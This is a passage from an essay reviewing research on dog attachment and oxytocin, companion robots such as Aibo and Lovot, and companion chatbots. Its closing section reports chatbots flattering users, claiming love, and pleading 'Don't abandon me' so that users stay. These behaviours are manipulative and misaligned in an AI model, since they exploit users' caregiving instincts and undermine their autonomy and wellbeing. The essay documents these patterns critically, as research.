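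One of these places is in a gene called *GTF2I*, which is a plausible candidate because mice with only one working copy are more sociable than normal, and people whose deletion spares the gene do not show the extreme sociability. Dogs do not have Williams-Beuren syndrome itself, though. People with the syndrome are missing around 30 genes, whereas the variant in dogs is a short piece of DNA in a part of *GTF2I* that does not code for protein.

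How that variant could affect behaviour is still unclear. Tandon and colleagues examined brainstem tissue from six elderly male dogs, three with each version. The gene's overall activity did not differ between the two groups. One segment of the gene seemed to be used less in dogs with the newer version, but the difference narrowly missed the team's threshold for significance. In a larger set of 22 dogs, one group of genes differed in activity, but the difference was no longer significant after the team corrected for multiple tests. VonHoldt's figure for how common the two versions are came from just 16 dogs. *Sociality genes are associated with human-directed social behaviour* links retrievers' behaviour towards people to variants in another region, on chromosome 26. Selection for sociability seems likely to have acted on many genes, and the evidence for any particular one is still weak.

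### Dogs' attachment to their owners

A sociable dog might like people in general without being attached to anyone. To find out whether dogs form attachments, the Hungarian researcher József Topál and his colleagues adapted the Strange Situation for them in 1998. *Human-directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation* (Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure as seven two-minute episodes in a room with toys. The owner and a stranger come and go, and the dog spends one episode alone. Topál's team concluded that dogs' bond with their owners was comparable to a child's attachment to a parent. Other laboratories have since confirmed that dogs are friendlier to their owner than to the stranger, explore more when the owner is there, and show distress when the owner leaves.

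In the Strange Situation, the dog first enters the room with its owner, so it may explore less with the stranger later simply because the room is no longer new. Palmer and Custance balanced the order in a 2008 experiment and still found that owners served as a secure base. The procedure is also a poor test of the safe haven, since it contains little to frighten a dog. In 2013 Márta Gácsi's group exposed dogs to stressful encounters with people, recorded their heart rate and behaviour, and found evidence that the owner served as a safe haven.

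In *Comment on “Human-directed attachment behaviour in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation”*, Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023) count both experiments as evidence that dogs have a working attachment system. They add that shelter dogs and guide dogs can form new attachments as adults. A dog's bond is therefore specific but not permanent, which is useful for an animal that may change homes.

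Living with people does not make every domestic animal attached to its owner. In *Domestication and exposure to human social stimuli are not sufficient*, Gábor, Pérez Fraga and colleagues (2024) tested young companion pigs and dogs in the Strange Situation. Only the dogs treated their owner and the stranger differently in the ways that indicate attachment. Something in dogs' own history must therefore matter, whether it was selection for dependence on people or the social life of their wolf ancestors.

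In *Can you read my poker-face?*, Canori, Pedretti and colleagues (2026) tested how dogs react when their owner stays but stops responding, rather than leaving as in the Strange Situation. They borrowed the method from research on infants, who become distressed when a parent suddenly goes blank-faced. Each of 37 dogs faced its owner through a wide-meshed net, and in a separate run faced a trainer it had known for at least three months. The person smiled and chatted, and in other phases stared blankly or sat facing away.

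When the person stared blankly, the dogs wagged their tails less, licked their noses less and spent less time facing the person. The researchers had thought the dogs might try harder to win the person back. The dogs generally signalled more to the owner than to the trainer, and faced the owner for longer even during the blank stare.

Canori and colleagues compare the drop in signals to the withdrawal seen in infants. That may be right, but the net prevented pawing and nuzzling, two obvious ways for a dog to get attention. The dogs were also most active in the first friendly phase and less so in later ones, so they may have lost interest. Their preference for the owner could reflect greater familiarity, since the experiment had no complete stranger. The experiment is better evidence that dogs react to people responding to them than that they are attached.

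### Wolves that attach to people

In 2005 Topál's team argued that dogs had evolved the capacity for attachment to people during domestication. They compared hand-reared dogs and wolves at 16 weeks old, and only the dogs distinguished clearly between their carer and a stranger. But the wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months before the test, while the dogs still lived with their carers.

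Hansen Wheat and colleagues hand-reared 10 wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies in the same way from the age of ten days and tested them at 23 weeks, always with the same carer and the same stranger. Both species greeted the carer more than the stranger, followed her more when she left, had more physical contact with her and explored more when she was there. The wolves also paced, a sign of stress, but paced less when the carer returned after leaving them alone with the stranger.

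Gácsi and colleagues, who include Topál, made four main objections:

- The animals already knew the room, although the test is supposed to unsettle them with an unfamiliar one.
- One woman played the carer for every animal, so none was tested with a carer of its own.
- The wolves crouched and tucked in their tails when the stranger came in. They may have preferred the carer only because the stranger frightened them.
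- The wolves often tried to follow the stranger out while the carer was still in the room, which is odd if she was their secure base.

In *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions*, Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2023) replied that the pacing proved the wolves were stressed enough, and that the 2005 experiment had not measured stress. They also argued that even a few attached wolves show that the capacity is not unique to dogs.

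The reply is convincing about the familiar room but less so about fear of the stranger. Running to a carer when frightened counts as one of the four markers of attachment only if the animal seeks out that particular person, and the wolves might have run to anyone they knew.

Better evidence comes from adult wolves. In *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*, Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues (2020) tested ten wolves in an unfamiliar forest and nine pet dogs in a car park. The handler and an unfamiliar woman stood beside the leashed animal, then one of them walked away and hid for three minutes. Both wolves and dogs whined and moved about more when the handler left, and pulled harder in her direction. They explored more when the handler stayed.

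Mere fear of the unfamiliar woman does not explain the results well, because it should also have made the wolves more agitated when she held the leash with the handler still beside them. They licked their lips more in that situation but were otherwise no more agitated. For safety, the researchers never left the wolves loose or alone, so they could not test every marker, but the results meet several of them.

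Most of these handlers had not raised the wolves themselves, so Lenkei and colleagues doubt that the bond comes from a pup's tie to its mother. They suggest that wolves bond with people the way they bond with other members of the pack.

If wolves can attach to people, the ancestors of dogs probably could too. Living wolves are only a stand-in for those extinct ancestors, but they are the best one available. Domestication would then have made attachment to people easier without creating the capacity for it. The wolves in these experiments were intensively hand-reared and could still be wary of strangers, whereas ordinary pet dogs attach without such rearing. Gácsi and colleagues say they never believed that attachment in dogs came from nowhere, so the two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests.

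People can also bond with wolves. In *Bonded by nature*, trainers bonded as strongly with wolves as with dogs raised in similar conditions. People who choose to work with wolves are not typical, but their bonds make it harder to argue that dogs needed special adaptations before anyone could love them.

### Parasites or partners

In *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997), the British psychologist John Archer asked why natural selection had not eliminated pet-keeping, since owners give food, time and affection to an animal that carries none of their genes. Archer argued that pets manipulate responses that evolved for human relationships, mainly those between parent and child. Infant-like features attract the owner at first, and the pet then holds the owner's affection by offering a less conditional relationship than most people do. On this account, a pet is a social parasite, an animal that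 lives off another species' social behaviour, as a cuckoo chick does when it gets a smaller bird to feed it.

MacLean and Hare accept much the same mechanism, but think both dogs and people find the relationship rewarding. The relationship could be both parasitic and mutually beneficial, because parasitism is a claim about reproductive success, whereas the case for mutual benefit usually concerns well-being. Someone could be happier because of a dog and still raise fewer children, or the other way round. A dog's attachment to its owner does not rule out parasitism, since a parasite could be fond of its host.

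Archer's argument explains how dogs obtain care better than it shows that giving this care lowers people's reproductive success. Dogs have guarded camps, helped hunters and herded livestock, so for much of history their help may well have made up for the food they ate. The argument fits better with modern pets that have no work to do. But calling even these pets parasites would require evidence that their owners raise fewer surviving children because of them, and the resemblance between dogs and infants is not evidence of that.

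Owners believe they get something back. In *Dogs' Gazing Behavior to Humans Is Related to Their Liveliness*, owners whose dogs looked mainly at them during a mildly unsettling test reported more emotional comfort from the dog than owners whose dogs hardly looked at anyone. Attentive dogs may be more comforting, or affectionate owners may teach their dogs to look at them.

Dogs now vastly outnumber wolves. In return, people control where many of them live, what they eat and whether they breed. Attachment can also harm dogs, since some become so distressed when left alone that their owners treat the distress as a behavioural problem.

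The worst harms to dogs come from breeding them for their looks. There are about 400 registered breeds, and Hansen Wheat and colleagues note in their reply that nearly all of them are less than 200 years old. Breeders selected for these looks deliberately, unlike the slow selection around ancient camps. A pug's shortened skull gives it a flat, babyish face but also crowds its airway, and many pugs struggle to breathe.

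Breeding can also make a dog's mood harder to read. In *Domestication constrains the ability of dogs to convey emotions via facial expressions*, Hobkirk and Twiss (2024) could identify nine emotional states from the facial movements of captive wolves but were less successful with rescue dogs. They attribute the difference to the altered shape of dogs' faces, although life in kennels may also have affected the dogs. Markings may have the same effect. *What Is Written on a Dog’s Face?*, an analysis of 103 companion dogs, found that people tended to judge expressiveness more accurately in dogs with plainer faces.

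Human taste alone is unlikely to correct these harms, because buyers usually become attached to a puppy before they have to live with its health problems. In such breeds, people arguably exploit dogs more than the reverse.

### What co-evolution would require

People often say that humans and dogs co-evolved, and Nagasawa's team used the word in the title of their paper on the gaze loop. In biology, co-evolution requires more than a long shared history. Each species must have changed genetically in response to the other. For example, a flower and the moth that pollinates it have co-evolved if the flower's tube and the moth's tongue each lengthened in response to the other.

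Co-evolution in the strict sense requires that dogs and people each evolved in response to the other. Dogs almost certainly did, although the evidence for particular traits is patchy. But if dogs draw care by triggering a parental response that already existed, as Archer supposes and MacLean and Hare do too, people did not have to change at all. The "hijacking" account therefore does not support strict co-evolution.

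The nearest thing to evidence that dogs changed humans comes from genetics. *Did Dog Domestication Contribute to Language Evolution?* reports that genes favoured by selection in modern humans, compared with extinct relatives, overlap more than expected with genes implicated in the domestication of mammals, particularly dogs. The overlap is consistent with some researchers' view that humans domesticated themselves by becoming less aggressive towards one another, but it doesn't show that dogs caused the changes in people. Our ancestors also separated from those extinct relatives hundreds of thousands of years before dogs existed, so many of the changes may predate dogs.

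A stronger case that people evolved in response to dogs would need a human gene variant that affects how people respond to dogs, and evidence that it spread because people who lived with dogs left more descendants. People have certainly changed their customs to accommodate dogs, but customs can change within a generation without any change in people's genes.

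## Robots modelled on dogs

If dogs draw care by triggering people's existing parental response, a machine with the right cues might trigger it too. Sony began selling its robot dog Aibo in 1999, and other companies have since built animal-like robots that they hope people will love. Some researchers have turned the idea into a general approach to building social robots, which are robots that can take part in human group life. They call it ethorobotics, after ethology, the study of animal behaviour.

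### The case for copying animals

In *Ethorobotics*, Miklósi, Korondi and colleagues (2017) argue for the approach and reject the assumption that a social robot should be as human-like as possible. Two of them, Ádám Miklósi and Márta Gácsi, were also sceptics in the dispute about whether wolves attach to people.

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more human-like, until the likeness is close but imperfect. Affection then collapses, he argued, and recovers only when the likeness is almost perfect. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley.

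Miklósi and colleagues explain the uncanny valley by how animals recognise their own species. An animal needs to tell its own species from similar ones, because mating with the wrong one can leave it with fewer offspring. It therefore judges anything that looks like its own species more strictly than animals that are obviously different. On this account, people notice every flaw in an android but don't mind that a dog isn't human. This is one of several explanations, and Miklósi and colleagues argue for it but don't test it with an experiment of their own.

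They also doubt that a perfectly humanlike android would stay that way. People turn their heads to see what someone else is looking at. A robot with all-round vision would not need to, and engineers would have little reason to limit its vision. As robots improved, they would stop behaving like people and might fall into a second uncanny valley beyond human likeness.

Ethorobotics starts from a robot's job and surroundings, which Miklósi and colleagues call its niche, and gives the robot whatever body suits that niche. Dogs are the main evidence that this could work. They look nothing like people, yet they fit into human households because they have what the paper calls social competence, the ability to behave as others expect and follow the group's rules.

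Dogs are also a more practical model than humans. Engineers cannot reliably reproduce most of the skills on published lists of what a human-like robot needs. A dog's social skills are simpler, and Miklósi and colleagues think a few would be enough to start with: attachment to people, basic communication, the ability to learn from training, and some useful function.

Researchers at Eötvös Loránd University and the technical university in Budapest tested a simple robot modelled on dogs, called MogiRobi. It has two ear-like parts that turn up or back, and a rear antenna that moves up, down and sideways, much like a tail. *Emotion Attribution to a Non-Humanoid Robot in Different Social Situations* examines whether people attribute emotions to it. A person steered the robot by remote control, so the study concerns how people interpret dog-like movements and does not show whether a robot could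 choose the right ones by itself.

A dog's movements may be the easiest part of it to copy. *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots* (Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people said that what they liked best about dogs, compared with robots, was their emotions, their personality and the way they show attachment. All three are hard to model convincingly. A wagging tail is easy to build, but owners presumably value it because they believe the dog is pleased.

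Miklósi and colleagues think companionship can't be built into a robot and develops only if the person and the robot spend enough time together in the right way. They don't assume that a person will become attached to a robot that shows attachment. They also expect people to keep control of such robots, because people can close down a niche when they no longer want it filled. That seems too optimistic for companion robots. If the robot works as intended, its owner will be attached to it and may fight to keep it.

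### How Aibo and Lovot use animal cues

Researchers studying oxytocin have compared Aibo and Lovot with dogs more directly than any other robots. The current Aibo, released in 2018, is a 30-centimetre puppy with flapping ears. Lovot, made by the Japanese company Groove X, is a soft, wheeled creature about 43 centimetres tall that resembles no real animal. It moves at one or two kilometres an hour and makes sounds like a seal's.

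Groove X says openly that it wants people to become attached to its robot. In the Government of Japan's *A Robot that Nurtures Love* (2021), the company's press officer, Ikegami Miki, describes the concept as "not doing any work but giving humans a sense of reassurance" and nurturing attachment by being around them. In the terms of attachment theory, the robot is therefore meant to be a safe haven.

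Lovot's eyes are its most elaborate feature. Six layers of flat displays form each iris and pupil, which lets the robot make natural-looking eye contact. Software engineers and animators designed how the eyes move and how fast they blink, and Groove X says there are more than a billion combinations of eye movements.

Lovot sees with cameras rather than its eyes. One on its head covers all directions, and a second, heat-sensitive camera distinguishes people from objects. A dog has to turn its eyes to look at someone, so its gaze indicates something about its attention, but Lovot could follow a person around the room with its eyes shut. Its designers added the gaze only for its effect on the person.

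Both robots also respond to touch. Aibo has touch sensors on its head, back and chin and pressure sensors in its paws, and it acts happy when someone pets it. Lovot has sensors all over its body, and an air system keeps it at 37 to 39°C, about as warm as a dog. If someone strokes its belly, it slowly closes its eyes and makes a breathing sound. If someone presses its nose, it shakes and makes a laughing sound. Its sounds come from a synthesiser that simulates vocal cords, not from recordings, so each cry is slightly different.

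Lovot also moves its arms as if asking for a hug, and Aibo's owners can give it virtual food and water in a phone app. These features appeal to the caregiving system by giving the owner something to look after. But unlike a dog's hunger, these needs are optional. Klumpe and colleagues describe a study of online forums about an early Aibo, which found that owners enjoyed the illusion of life but still saw the robot as a piece of technology, in a one-sided relationship they could pause whenever they liked.

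Aibo also has features that could make one robot feel different from another. It uses its cameras to tell people apart, and it remembers its owner's face. Its personality develops through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring a reward. Two Aibos with different owners should therefore behave differently. ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the result a "disarming illusion of a personality".

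As Ainsworth argued, people are attached to a particular individual and won't accept a substitute. A mass-produced robot starts out interchangeable with every other robot of its model, but recognition and learning give it a history with one household that a new robot would lack. However, anyone with access to an Aibo's settings can erase that history by returning the robot to its blank starting state, which leaves the body intact but removes whatever made it that owner's dog.

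An owner's bond with such a robot also depends on the manufacturer. Aibo sold 20,000 units in its first six months, according to CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy ‘aibo’* (2026). In the summer of 2026 Sony said it would stop selling the robot in Japan once stocks ran out, but would continue repairs there and sales in the United States, according to Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026). By late November Aibo was sold out and no longer in production. Sony repairs robots that owners donate and finds them new homes in hospitals and other facilities. The Sony official who runs the scheme said owners feel as though they are sending off their own child. This is a company's description of its customers, but it suggests that some of them see their Aibo as more than an appliance.

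### Oxytocin in Lovot owners

Imamura, Gozu and colleagues (2023), in *Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships*, tested whether people bond with Lovot in the way Nagasawa's team had proposed for dogs. They chose Lovot partly because it can match a person's gaze, and partly because it doesn't imitate a real animal, so that people's feelings about dogs or cats would not affect the results.

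The researchers recruited 24 women who had lived with a Lovot for more than two months and 23 who had no experience with one. Both groups were in their mid-thirties on average, and the researchers tested all the women in the same phase of the menstrual cycle. Each woman gave urine samples on three consecutive mornings. On the middle day she also spent 15 minutes with a Lovot in a room furnished like a home. The owners brought their own robots.

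After correction for dilution of the urine, morning oxytocin averaged 2,289 picograms per millilitre in the owners and 1,051 in the non-owners. The gap is so large that the two groups can hardly have overlapped.

The researchers had also predicted that the 15 minutes of contact would raise the owners' oxytocin, as contact with a dog had seemed to do. The owners' average went from 1,972 to 2,078 and the non-owners' from 937 to 1,003, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers therefore found no sign of the short-term rise that the gaze loop requires, even with a robot chosen for its gaze. As with dogs, urine samples could have missed a brief pulse of the hormone.

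The owners did behave more affectionately than the non-owners. They hugged the robot for an average of 40 seconds, compared with 5 seconds, and imitated its movements about three times as often. The groups didn't differ significantly in how long they stroked the robot or how often they talked to it. The researchers kept the session to 15 minutes because people in a preliminary test became bored after 20, which is a concern for a robot meant to hold people's affection for years.

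One heading in the paper states that living with a Lovot increases oxytocin. The comparison can't establish that, because the women chose whether to own one. Women with high oxytocin may be more inclined to buy an affectionate robot, or something else, such as loneliness or stress, may both raise oxytocin and make a Lovot more appealing.

The groups differed in ways that make this plausible. The owners were more mentally fatigued and scored higher on a questionnaire about extreme closeness to pets and dependence on them. They also tended to be lonelier and more anxious by temperament, though these two differences fell just short of statistical significance. Oxytocin rises under stress as well as in affectionate contact, so a more troubled group could have higher levels even if the robot had no effect.

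The owners also reported more anxiety than the non-owners just before meeting the robot. Imamura and colleagues suggest that the owners were upset at being apart from their Lovots, which would be the second marker of attachment. A simpler explanation is that the owners were more anxious people to begin with.

The researchers found no correlation between a woman's usual oxytocin level and her behaviour towards the robot, though one might expect the most affectionate owners to have the highest levels if living with Lovot had raised oxytocin. They acknowledge that they had no measurements from before the owners got their Lovots, and recommend a trial that follows the same people for at least six months. Assigning the robots at random would be better still, because it would prevent systematic differences between the two groups at the start.

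Several of the researchers had an interest in the result. The paper lists Groove X and the cosmetics company Shiseido among its authors' employers. Shiseido's ethics committee approved the study, and its research centre hosted it. Takefumi Kikusui, a co-author, had also worked on the 2015 experiments with dogs. These connections don't make the measurements wrong, and the team published its failed prediction, but an independent group should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

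### A month with a dog and a month with an Aibo

Klumpe and colleagues had the same people spend sessions with both a dog and a robot, which avoids comparing different kinds of people. They also wanted to know whether earlier results with robots reflected a real bond or a mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. If people have the same number of sessions with each, familiarity alone should not favour either.

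Nineteen female students at Auburn University in Alabama, aged 18 to 29, each spent a month with one dog and a month with one Aibo, in random order. They met each partner three times a week, for 12 sessions with each, in a stall where they petted it, played with it and gave it commands. Each student chose her Aibo's name, gender, eye colour and collar. The researchers reset each robot before a new student met it, so that its learning started afresh. They collected urine before and after the first, sixth and twelfth sessions with each partner.

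By the end of the month, oxytocin tended to rise during sessions with the dogs and fall during sessions with the Aibos. The change in these responses over the month differed significantly between the dogs and the robots (p = 0.002).

However, when the researchers compared dogs and Aibos directly at each point, none of the differences was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.416 at the first session, 0.231 at the sixth and 0.064 at the twelfth, the last just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

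These comparisons also rest on very few people. Judging by the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, the first two tests used nine women and the last used eight. With so few, one or two unusual urine samples could create a difference or hide one. The abstract's unqualified claim that oxytocin increased with dogs and decreased with Aibos is therefore too strong.

The advantage for dogs was clearer in the students' own reports. After each month, they filled in a questionnaire about emotional attachment to pets, adapted to apply to robots too. They reported stronger attachment to the dogs, by about one standard deviation (d = 1.02, p = 0.002), which psychologists consider large. The difference was not significant in a fuller statistical model that included the order of the partners and the students' personality, perhaps because there were too few students for so many factors.

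Most students also thought a robot could not be as good a companion as a dog. This was the answer in 79% of 38 responses, which include repeat answers from the same students at different stages. Five students changed their minds, three in favour of dogs and two in favour of robots. Students praised dogs for their liveliness, free will and range of emotion, and robots mainly for being less work. One student objected that "the human is mainly controlling the robot, which is not genuine".

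This group was unlikely to prefer the robot, since all but one of the students had owned a dog and the activities were things that dogs do well. Aibo's other abilities, such as taking photographs, made little difference. A robot whose personality develops over time may also need more than 12 sessions to become distinctive.

The dogs were unusual too. They were 11 Labradors that the university had bred and trained to detect odours, and they lived in individual kennels and did not go home with the students. They may have been especially eager for company, which would have made them more appealing than an average pet, or they may have cared more about toys and work than about cuddling. The experiment covered only the first month of getting to know a dog or a robot, so it provides little evidence about bonds that have lasted for years.

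Klumpe and colleagues also conclude that students started to form a social bond with both the dogs and the Aibos, and that the bond with the dogs was deeper. The second conclusion is reasonable, but the first would need a comparison with something nobody expects to bond with, such as a remote-controlled car, and the experiment had none. The attachment questionnaire also didn't test for the four markers, and the published results don't show whether any student missed her Aibo or went to it for comfort.

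However, Imamura and colleagues cite a nursing-home trial in which people reported as much attachment to a robot dog as to a live one after eight weeks. Nursing-home residents may have less contact with real dogs than students do, and more reason to welcome a substitute. Klumpe and colleagues recommend studying people who can't keep a dog, since they are most likely to want a robot.

### The companion robots of 2026

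Several companies announced or promoted new companion robots in 2026. Most of the companies' claims about bonding are still predictions, because few of the robots have reached homes.

The most ambitious of these robots is the Familiar, a furry, freckled robot from the American company Familiar Machines and Magic. Colin Angle, the former head of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, unveiled the prototype in May 2026. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet*, reports that it should go on sale in 2027. Its makers say it will learn the routines and moods of the people it lives with, nuzzle them when they are stressed, and nudge them when they stare at a phone for too long.

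Ira Renfrew, a co-founder, told Banino that the Familiar has no screen or notifications and "no business model that profits from your time and engagement". He wants owners to become more connected to their own lives, not more attached to the machine. That aim is appealing, but it seems hard to reconcile with Angle's promise of machines that can "build and sustain human connection". The company expects the price to be similar to the cost of owning a pet, which could mean a single purchase or continuing payments. If owners have to keep paying, the company will profit from their attachment even if it earns nothing from the time they spend with the robot.

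Dynamic Creatures, a spinout of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, has built two prototypes. Danielle is a lavender poodle with big eyes and fuzzy ears, built on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot. Hugo is a mountain troll. *The Boston Dynamics spinout building robots you’ll actually want to hug* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes both as internal experiments. The company's business is building moving versions of other companies' characters for places such as theme parks. A visitor might adore such a robot for an afternoon, but would need to meet it repeatedly to form a lasting bond.

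Marc Theermann, one of the founders, says the company will probably never make a realistic robot and is "going heavily cartoonish". Miklósi and colleagues recommend much the same way of avoiding the uncanny valley, although Theermann's reasoning seems to come from the entertainment business and not from ethology.

By contrast, Jennie, a robot Labrador puppy from the Californian company Tombot, is designed to pass for a real animal. Jim Henson's Creature Shop, best known for the Muppets, did the artistic design. Jennie can't stand up and is meant to lie on a pillow. It turns its head, plays recorded puppy sounds and reacts differently to gentle and vigorous petting, according to eWeek's *Good Dog! CEO's Mother Inspires Creation of Robot Companion Jennie*. Leaving out walking makes the robot much simpler, and may matter little if people mainly want to hold and stroke it.

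Tombot intends Jennie mainly for people with dementia or milder cognitive problems, and for others who can't keep a live animal. Dezeen's *Jennie robot by Tombot* describes a phone app that lets users name the robot and monitor engagement with it. Tombot also wants to register Jennie with the FDA, the American medical regulator. Evidence that the robot helps anyone has to come from trials of robot animals in care, because registration alone would not show this.

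In June 2026 Tombot raised $7 million to begin manufacturing, and said it had more than 23,000 pre-orders and waitlist sign-ups. It had not yet shipped any robots (Stan, 2026, *Tombot raises $7m to bring its robotic dog Jennie to market*). The company planned its first deliveries for the autumn, but there seem to have been no reports of any by early December. The 23,000 figure is a weak measure of demand, because people can join a waitlist without buying a robot, and it does not measure attachment.

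Chinese companies have moved faster. Vbot has begun delivering SuperDog, a $3,000 robot sold as a companion, to customers in China, and showed it in Europe in September, according to Ubergizmo's *Vbot Launched SuperDog, a $3,000 AI Robot Companion, in Europe* (2026). In November Unitree, a large robot maker, launched a 19-kilogram robot dog that can chat, dance and climb slopes. It costs 43,900 yuan, or about $6,150, and drew an order for 1,000 units on its first day, according to Global Times' *Unitree’s first consumer-grade robotic dog* (2026). Unitree and its partner are selling it as a collectible with a celebrity tie-in, so some buyers may not be looking for a companion.

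## How companion chatbots invite attachment and discourage leaving

A robot dog can look up at its owner and lean into a hand, while a chatbot on a phone can ask how a job interview went, agree that the interviewer was rude, and bring the subject up again a week later. People associate this sort of conversation with someone who cares about them, and they respond to it even when they know a program is producing the words.

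De Freitas compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and other people on seven features that he thinks strengthen a bond. AI companions have all seven to at least some degree. Pets have five of them, at least in part: they respond to people, are available on demand, rarely criticise, seem to have an inner life and prompt care. They fall short on seeming to understand feelings and affirming a person's point of view. Other people fall short on availability and withholding criticism.

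The ratings are De Freitas's own judgements about typical cases, and some are debatable. Many owners, for example, would say their dog knows when they are sad. The comparison also can't show how much each feature contributes to a bond, since chatbots offer all of them together.

Most of the evidence on individual features comes from users' own accounts. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because all 16 had formed a relationship, their accounts suggest what drew them in, but not how many people used chatbots with the same features without becoming attached.

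### Availability, attention and agreement

Unlike a friend, who may stop answering repeated late-night calls, a chatbot will always reply, and its users need not worry that frequent messages will annoy it, as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day. Some left it open while they worked, and others used it before bed. Constant availability makes such habits possible, but having one does not by itself mean that a user is attached to the chatbot.

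Some chatbots also remind users that they are available. One woman told her Replika she was afraid of ending up alone. It replied that she would meet plenty of people, "and you have me". She told Chen and Hiniker that after this the chatbot seemed less like a tool and more like a person.

Attentive replies make people feel heard. In experiments that De Freitas cites, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, mainly because people felt heard. These experiments are firmer evidence than the interviews, but they concern loneliness and don't show that feeling heard leads to attachment.

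Good listeners ask questions, and many chatbots end almost every reply with one. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which draws partly on the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, describes a common pattern in which the assistant praises a request, answers it and then offers something more, such as further ways to cook potatoes. Companion chatbots also do this when users talk about their feelings. One man told his companion on Grok that talking had made him feel better, a natural place to stop, but it asked him to describe the feeling and added, "I've got all the time for you." People have a strong habit of answering questions, so this probably lengthens conversations whether or not it deepens the bond.

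Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. When a woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, it replied that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. Another woman went to hers because it would take her side against her boyfriend. A dog may comfort someone after a quarrel but can't tell them they were right. Hiniker and colleagues also found a ChatGPT user who noticed the flattery but was still swayed by it, writing, "i hate how you frickin seduce me into thinking of resubscribing to you".

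### Memory and claimed feelings

Memory gives a chatbot a history with one user that no other copy of the program has, much as learning does for an Aibo. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion suddenly mentioned a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel that it cared. The woman with the Replika found it more endearing as it learned about her, but she had also spent more time with it by then, so familiarity may explain part of the change.

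Changes to the underlying model can break this continuity. After one upgrade, a user told Hiniker and colleagues that "it doesn't feel like my relationship at all anymore". The researchers suggest that developers could deliberately use discontinuity by having a team of chatbots serve each user, so that no single chatbot becomes irreplaceable and no upgrade feels like a bereavement. Nobody seems to have tested the idea, and some users might become attached to the team instead.

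People often grow close by taking turns revealing something risky and accepting what the other reveals. Hiniker and colleagues found chatbots imitating both sides of this exchange. A chatbot may confess a feeling of its own, or treat an ordinary remark as a brave confession and promise not to judge it. One autistic participant thought it was worth the $40 he paid to have a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have had the same trouble with its family.

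Hiniker and colleagues cite much older experiments in which people revealed more about themselves after a computer had "revealed" something about itself. Many of the people in such experiments denied that they were responding socially.

Some chatbots claim to be real or to be in love. After hearing this, one woman concluded that her companion "probably really did love me". Such claims can also affect people who don't believe them. A man sent his ChatGPT companion photos of bad staff meals, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He knew it was virtual, and said it knew this too, but he was still "deeply, deeply moved". *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour in chatbots, describes such exchanges as an illusion of two-way communication in a one-sided relationship.

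A small cue can be enough to start a romance with a chatbot. One woman asked Claude for an essay, and it added an acknowledgement that, according to Chen and Hiniker, read "Thanks to my human partner". She asked what it meant, and they became a couple. Hiniker and colleagues, apparently describing the same event, quote the phrase as "my human romantic partner". In their version the chatbot made the advance, but in Chen and Hiniker's the user may have read romance into "partner", which could just mean a collaborator.

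### Faces, notifications and scores

Other features come from the app around the language model. Some apps give the companion an animated face or generate photographs of it. One man preferred Nomi to Replika because Nomi's pictures looked like a normal person. Another wanted to leave the Kindroid app but went back because his companions could wave and move their mouths when they talked.

Such features encourage anthropomorphism, which predicts emotional attachment, according to Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I*. People may also begin to see a human mind in something they have grown fond of. A voice presumably has a similar effect, though there is less evidence about it. Voice also makes it easy to put a chatbot into a physical body. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes stuffed animals from the company Curio that use a language model to talk to children as young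 as three.

A companion that sends the first message seems to have been thinking about its user. One woman disliked the notifications she received while visiting her boyfriend, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" Another participant suspected that her companion's messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat. She still came to believe that the companion needed her because it could feel alive only while they were talking, and she responded to that apparent need.

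Some apps also display an affection score that rises as the user chats and may unlock more intimate behaviour. Like levels in a video game, the score gives people a reason to return that has little to do with comfort. A rising score could make the relationship feel as if it is progressing, or it could just make people want the next reward. No experiment seems to have separated these two effects.

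These features are stronger in combination. In a hypothetical example, Ana messages her companion at midnight because her manager criticised her in a meeting. It replies at once that the manager must feel threatened by her. It mentions how nervous she was about a presentation in March, says it has been thinking about her all evening, and asks what she wishes she had told him. Ana answers, feels better and says she is going to sleep. The companion replies that it hates the quiet after she leaves and that it has been wanting to tell her something.

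The first reply alone offers availability, agreement, memory, a claimed feeling and a question. Most of it could come from a good friend, although a chatbot does not spend the evening thinking about anyone. The second reply instead makes the companion seem to need Ana and holds back something that she can learn only by staying.

### Making the chatbot seem to need its user

De Freitas calls the appeal to Ana's concern "caregiving-system capture". An app keeps someone engaged by making the AI appear distressed, which activates the person's caregiving system. If the user is also attached to the AI, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them.

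Chen and Hiniker's participants described many such appeals. When one man complained to his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When a woman said good morning to hers and told it she loved it, it kept asking whether she meant it. Hiniker and colleagues interviewed a user who could press a button to replace a plea such as "Don't abandon me" with a new reply, but felt bad doing so, as if ignoring what the companion had said. The researchers also saw chatbots ask users to do chores to earn money for them, or to change schools to be closer.

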